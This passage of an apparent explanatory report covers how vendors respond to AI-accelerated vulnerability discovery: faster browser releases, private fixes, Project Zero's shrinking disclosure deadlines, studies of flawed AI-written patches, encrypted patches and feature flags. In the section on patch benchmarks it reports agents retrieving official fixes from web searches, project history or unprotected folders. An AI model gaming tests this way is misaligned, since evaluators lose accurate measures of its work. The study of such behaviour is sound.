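PHP2Shell is also a poor guide to ordinary flaws. It affected most of the world's websites, so dozens of companies watched for attacks and owners had an unusually strong reason to patch. A flaw in a little-known library gets far less attention from attackers and defenders. The cohttp probes and Ghost attacks are more typical, but two cases are too few to show how often attackers act within minutes and how often they wait for months.

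These cases also can't show what would have happened under a different release policy. Without Patch the Planet, Calif might have missed the PHP flaw, or another team might have found it a month later with a public model. Attackers might have found it first, or the problem might have remained theoretical for years, as it had since 2024. Even if attackers were known to have used AI, it would still be unclear whether they could have built the exploit without it.

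## Shorter release cycles, quieter fixes and AI-written patches

Browser makers now ship fixes much faster than they did at the start of 2026. This gives attackers less time to study a fix before users can install it. But it also leaves less time for testing, and a faulty fix can expose even users who update promptly.

### Faster browser updates

Mozilla's move from monthly to roughly weekly small updates should cut Firefox's release gap well below the 19-day median that Xiao and colleagues found. A fix should wait about a week at most if Mozilla puts it in the next small update rather than holding it for a major version.

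In September Google began releasing a major version of Chrome every two weeks, twice as often as before, as Lilly reports in *Google Doubles Chrome Update Velocity With New 2-Week Patch Schedule* (2026). Smaller security updates come out in between, though it is unclear how often. Lilly's *Record AI Bug Fixes Push Google To Twice-Weekly Chrome Updates* (2026) reported a move to two a week in July, but TechSpot's *AI is finding so many Chrome security flaws* said only that Google "may" do this. At the end of October, Ament and colleagues still described Chrome's updates as weekly.

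Chrome 157 came out on 3 November with 213 security fixes. Chrome Releases' *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) begins its list with seven critical flaws, which researchers had reported 26 to 56 days earlier. Faster releases shorten only the last part of that time, because someone first has to confirm the flaw, write a fix and test it. Google is also trying to speed up these earlier steps. Its *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes using Gemini models to find, sort and patch flaws in Chrome.

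According to *How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026), testing and delivery usually hold up an urgent patch. In an emergency, a vendor can assign a developer and write the code quickly. But a poorly tested update can destroy users' data or stop a phone from working until it is sent back for repair. People who have had a bad update are also less likely to install the next one. A broken mobile app does less damage, because users can download a corrected version from the app store. Browsers are probably closer to apps, which makes them among the easiest programs to update more often.

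Microsoft still releases most Windows fixes once a month. Its October batch covered a record 1,413 flaws, as Kovacs reported in *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (2026). That is about twice July's record. Attackers can't read Microsoft's source code, so a weekly schedule wouldn't shorten the release gap much, but it would get finished fixes to users sooner. A fix finished at a random point in the month waits about two weeks on average for release, and an attacker who finds the flaw during that time has a zero-day. But with weekly releases, administrators would have to test updates and restart machines about four times as often. Microsoft avoids some of this extra work by fixing only the most urgent flaws outside the monthly schedule, sometimes with patches that need no restart.

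### Keeping fixes private

Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes out of public code until they are ready to ship. Mozilla already describes such fixes as ordinary improvements, but KIberblick notes that GLM-5.3 identified the important ones.

The table below estimates how much secrecy would help if attackers need one day to build an exploit and they use every fix they study in an attack.

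| Time the fix is public before the update | Half of the remaining users update every | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 19 days | 4 days | 24 days |
| 7 days | 4 days | 12 days |
| 3.5 days | 4 days | 8 days |
| None | 4 days | 5 days |
| None | 1 day | Less than a day |

On these assumptions, keeping fixes private would help Firefox users more than releasing updates twice as often. It would not protect users who have yet to install an update, because attackers can compare the old and new versions as soon as the update ships.

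Many open-source projects would find it hard to prepare fixes in private. When Anil Madhavapeddy fixed the flaw in the OCaml library cohttp, he made the proposed change public so that more people would check it. A private fix gets fewer reviewers and testers, so it is more likely to contain a mistake. Large projects such as Firefox can set up a private copy of the code with its own automated tests, but a volunteer project may have nobody to run one.

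Open-source maintainers also have less control over delivery. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, points out that Google can send small updates straight to people's browsers, while the developers of OCaml and Docker don't control the machines that run their software. A fix to a library has to pass through the makers of other products before it reaches users. Keeping the fix private until users can install it means telling those makers in advance, and the PHP embargo, with close to 100 vendors, showed how easily such advance notice can leak.

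He mainly objects that secrecy no longer works, even when nobody leaks the code. Given only a rough idea of the cohttp flaw, his AI agent built an exploit for a test server in under a minute. He also cites a 2026 flaw in the programming tool marimo that attackers first tried to exploit nine hours after the advisory, when no proof of concept was public. Simon Willison, whom Schneier quotes, agrees that such speed seems incompatible with how open-source projects handle embargoes.

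Madhavapeddy is probably right about small libraries with familiar kinds of flaws. A rumour that Firefox has a memory bug is much less useful to an attacker, because Firefox has millions of lines of code and presumably several such bugs at any time. The experiments suggest that patches still help attackers, since GPT-5.6 triggered many more flaws when it had the patched program, even though the programs were fairly small. So keeping a fix private should still delay attacks on a large program somewhat, as long as its developers also don't reveal where the flaw is.

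Chrome's practice is a compromise. Google may restrict access to bug reports until a majority of users have the fix, or for longer if other projects use the same faulty code, according to an announcement on Chrome Releases. But the announcement also links to a public list of every code change since the previous version, so attackers can still read the fix, though not the explanation or any test input in the restricted reports.

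Ament and colleagues also advise developers not to fix several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. This would have made the attack harder for GLM-5.3, which had to get past several protections in Firefox to reach a visitor's files. But developers would knowingly leave one of the flaws open for longer. They would also need to work out which flaws could be combined, which isn't easy in a release with 213 fixes.

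### Publishing after a fixed number of days

Google's Project Zero used to publish the details of a flaw 30 days after the patch, if the vendor met the 90-day deadline. Since November, it has counted the time to publication only from the day it reports the flaw. The next table shows when the details come out relative to the fix's release, under the old rule and the three limits that Project Zero plans to use in turn.

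| Fix ships | Old rule | 90 days (now) | 60 days (February 2027) | 30 days (January 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | 30 days after | 70 days after | 40 days after | 10 days after |
| Day 50 | 30 days after | 40 days after | 10 days after | 20 days before |
| Day 80 | 30 days after | 10 days after | 20 days before | 50 days before |

The present rule is more lenient than the old one toward vendors that finish early. ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* reported that Project Zero tried something similar in 2020 to encourage thorough patches and wider installation. The 30-day limit is much stricter. If a vendor needs 50 days, its users will be exposed for 20 days to anyone who reads Project Zero's website.

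Silvanovich reports that vendors raised three objections to cutting the limit all at once. A sudden cut could harm users by giving attackers details of unfixed flaws while vendors were still improving their processes. Vendors might fix Project Zero's reports before more serious ones from other people. And a vendor that couldn't meet the new limit might stop trying. Project Zero therefore chose to lower the limit over about 14 months.

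Whether a shorter limit helps depends on how many vendors meet it and how often attackers already have the flaw. In an invented example, ten vendors would each ship a fix on day 50. A 30-day limit gets nine to ship on day 30, but the tenth still ships on day 50. Customers of the first nine get the fix 20 days sooner, which matters only if attackers know of the flaw by then. The tenth vendor's customers face 20 days of danger that they might otherwise have avoided. The two effects balance if there is a 10% chance that attackers already have any given flaw. If three of the ten vendors miss the deadline, that chance has to be above 30% for the shorter limit to help.

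At its recent pace, Google would have trouble meeting a 30-day limit for its own browser. Of the seven critical flaws at the top of the Chrome 157 list, five took more than 30 days from report to update, though all seven took less than 60. Other researchers reported most of these flaws, and a deadline might have made Google fix them faster. But if even Google often needs more than a month, many vendors will probably miss the 2028 limit unless they change how they test and ship patches.

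A company can respond to a deadline by moving staff from other work, but a volunteer maintainer with a few spare hours a week can't. Half of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by May took at least five months to fix, so a 30-day disclosure deadline for all of them would have made many public before they were fixed.

Project Zero will not give vendors extra time for less severe flaws. It argues that severity affects how much damage a flaw can do, but not how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic, by contrast, sets a deadline of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Project Zero's point about discovery is sound, but an overloaded maintainer still has to decide what to fix first, and a single deadline makes it harder to prioritize the dangerous flaws.

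Project Zero also adopted the new rule to reduce its workload. It now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and Silvanovich says that agreeing with each vendor on whether a flaw is fixed was becoming unmanageable. Publishing on a fixed day requires no such agreement. Project Zero can still make exceptions when publication would cause very widespread harm. According to its policy, it has made five in 12 years, including for the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in computer processors.

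Since July 2025 Project Zero has also announced, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product it affects and when the deadline expires. Willis was concerned about fixes that a supplier has finished but other companies haven't yet put into their products. An early notice tells those companies to expect a fix. Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) gave the change a mixed review. The notices look riskier after cohttp, because they tell attackers where to search. A notice could be a useful hint if it names a small video decoder, but it hardly matters for a product as large as Windows, which everyone knows has undiscovered flaws.

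### Patches that don't close the flaw

AI models can also write patches, and maintainers need the help because 4,458 of the flaws Anthropic reported were still open in November. Two studies from 2026 suggest that many AI-written patches would be faulty without expert review.

In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 for the password manager company 1Password. Both models had the reduced safeguards that their developers offer to vetted security workers. The researchers chose six serious flaws, in the Linux kernel, Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging software ActiveMQ, the programming framework Spring AI and Google's Gemini CLI. Fixing each flaw correctly involved several files, functions or paths through the code.

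All six flaws became public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. Hoodlet told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that such exposure makes success rates artificially high in tests on older flaws.

For 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), each model wrote 540 patches per flaw. Sometimes it had one try, sometimes it could check its work with a supplied tool and try again, and sometimes it could explore freely. The researchers used nine different prompts, some of which gave the wrong cause or suggested the wrong fix. They excluded 400 attempts in which a model had looked for the official patch. These are the results for the other 6,080.

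| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Closed the flaw without side effects | 26.0% |
| Closed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Even when all the guidance was correct and carefully checked, only 31% of the patches were clean, compared with 15% when the guidance was wrong. More than a third of the patches that closed the flaw were fragile, meaning they blocked the known way of reaching the dangerous code but left that code in place. So fewer than about 31% of all the patches closed the flaw in a way likely to last, even counting those with side effects.

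Each attempt cost $2 to $3, or about $10 per clean patch. Finding out which patches are clean is the expensive part. In its comments to 1Password, Anthropic recommended checking patches by running the program instead of just reading the code, and keeping human experts as the final reviewers.

These rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary flaws, because the researchers picked complicated ones. A missing length check, for example, is much easier to repair. The researchers also deliberately put wrong information in some prompts and left the models on their default settings, and critics told 1Password that these choices may have held the models back. Results varied widely among the six flaws. AI models did most of the grading, with both models judging each patch and people reviewing disagreements. Stronger models have come out since. Still, a large share of the patches failed even when the guidance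 was correct, and the flaws were the kind defenders most want to fix quickly.

The second study shows that a faulty patch can pass a test that checks only whether the crash stops. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected 112 old bugs from 84 open-source projects, along with the developers' tests for the real fixes. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 90.2% of cases, but its patches passed the developers' tests in only 60.7%. For an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.0, the figures were 77.7% and 43.8%.

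Many benchmarks check only whether the crash stops, so they would wrongly count about a third of Opus 4.7's apparent successes. But failing a developer's test doesn't always mean the flaw is still there. In one PHP bug, a function crashed on certain mixtures of numbers and other data. A patch that rejects all such mixtures stops the crash and is secure, but it breaks programs that used the function properly. The study is therefore stronger evidence that AI-written patches break working programs than that they leave users open to attack.

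Le and colleagues also caught agents getting the official fix from a web search, the project's history or a badly protected folder. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, reports that all five of the reviewed benchmarks designed for AI agents had at least one of the weaknesses the paper identifies. A newer test, *PatchBench* (2026), moves old flaws into recent versions of the same program so that a model can't simply repeat a memorized fix.

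An incomplete patch can be worse than none. In the Spring AI case, text from a user could reach a component that runs expressions as code. The right fix was to replace the component with a restricted one, but the models often just filtered out particular characters. An attacker who compares the two versions learns which input worried the developers and where it goes, and can then look for input the filter misses. Meanwhile, users who installed the update believe they are safe, and administrators consider the flaw fixed. The incomplete October fix for PHP2Shell left users who updated promptly in this position for four weeks.

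Even a modest number of such failures would matter. Suppose one patch in ten is incomplete, attackers get around it at once, and the second fix arrives 30 days later. That would add an average of three days of exposure per patch, nearly as much as Firefox users would gain if Mozilla moved from weekly to twice-weekly updates. A vendor that ships faster by skipping review could easily be no better off.

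People can catch many of these mistakes before a patch ships. According to *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), Trail of Bits engineers supplied patches along with bug reports, and maintainers had accepted 37 patches by June. The engineers also added tests, which help maintainers check later fixes. But reviewers can miss mistakes, and Mierczuk and colleagues use two patches from this programme as a case study in the limits of AI-written fixes.

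### Unlocking a patch for everyone at once

In 2008, Brumley and colleagues proposed that vendors send out encrypted patches and later publish a short key, which could reach everyone within minutes. Attackers wouldn't be able to study a patch before users could install it.

Unlocking an update everywhere at once would remove the advantage of an attacker who gets it on the first day and goes after machines that are due to get it on the seventh. But vendors often spread out an update so that they can stop it if the first machines break. With a simultaneous unlock, they would lose the chance to catch a faulty update while only a few machines had it. A vendor could let a small group test the unlocked patch beforehand, though anyone in the group could study it or pass it on.

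Encryption would also do little for the companies that patch most slowly. They want to test an update on their own systems before installing it, and they can't do that until they have the key, which attackers would then have too. The proposal suits home computers and phones better, especially if the device can install the patch without waiting for its owner. Silvanovich notes that many devices only check for updates at set intervals and that people put off restarts. Lilly reports that Google is developing a way to patch Chrome without closing the user's tabs, which would remove part of that delay without encryption.

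### Protection that needs no patch

A vendor can sometimes protect users by switching off the faulty part of a program. Developers build in a feature flag, a setting the vendor can change remotely, and test the program in advance with the setting on and off. In 2019 Apple used one to disable group calls in FaceTime after people found that callers could listen in before anyone answered. Changing a flag takes very little data and no new code, so it is much faster than an ordinary update.

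Users lose the feature until a proper fix arrives, and the vendor must have built the flag before the emergency. Silvanovich describes a way to limit the loss of the feature. Meta ships some apps with two versions of its video-calling library and can switch between them remotely, so that it can go back if a new version causes trouble. A vendor could also include two different libraries that do the same job and turn off whichever one has the flaw, but the program would be larger and the vendor would have to test both. These methods are meant for a few emergencies, and nobody could provide a separate switch for each of 213 flaws.

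Other measures reduce the number of flaws that attackers can use. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting important components in memory-safe languages such as Rust, which prevent most of the errors that let an attacker read or change a program's memory. All seven critical flaws at the top of the Chrome 157 list were errors of this kind. Rewriting is slow and can introduce new mistakes, so it makes most sense for the parts of a program that handle data from strangers. Memory-safe languages also don't prevent other kinds of flaws. Cohttp is written in OCaml, which is memory-safe, but its flaw let a web request reach files outside the folder it was supposed to use.

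Vendors can also turn on protections that make the remaining memory errors harder to exploit. Xiao and colleagues mention Control Flow Guard and hardware shadow stacks, which stop an attacker from redirecting a program to code of their choice. In the experiments, standard protections of this kind defeated most of Mythos Preview's exploits. These protections can slow a program down or be incompatible with older software, and some need recent processors.

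These protections work even against flaws nobody has found yet, and they don't show attackers where any particular flaw is. But vendors still have to get them onto machines. A factory controller that hasn't had an update in years won't get a rewritten component or a newer processor until its owner replaces it.
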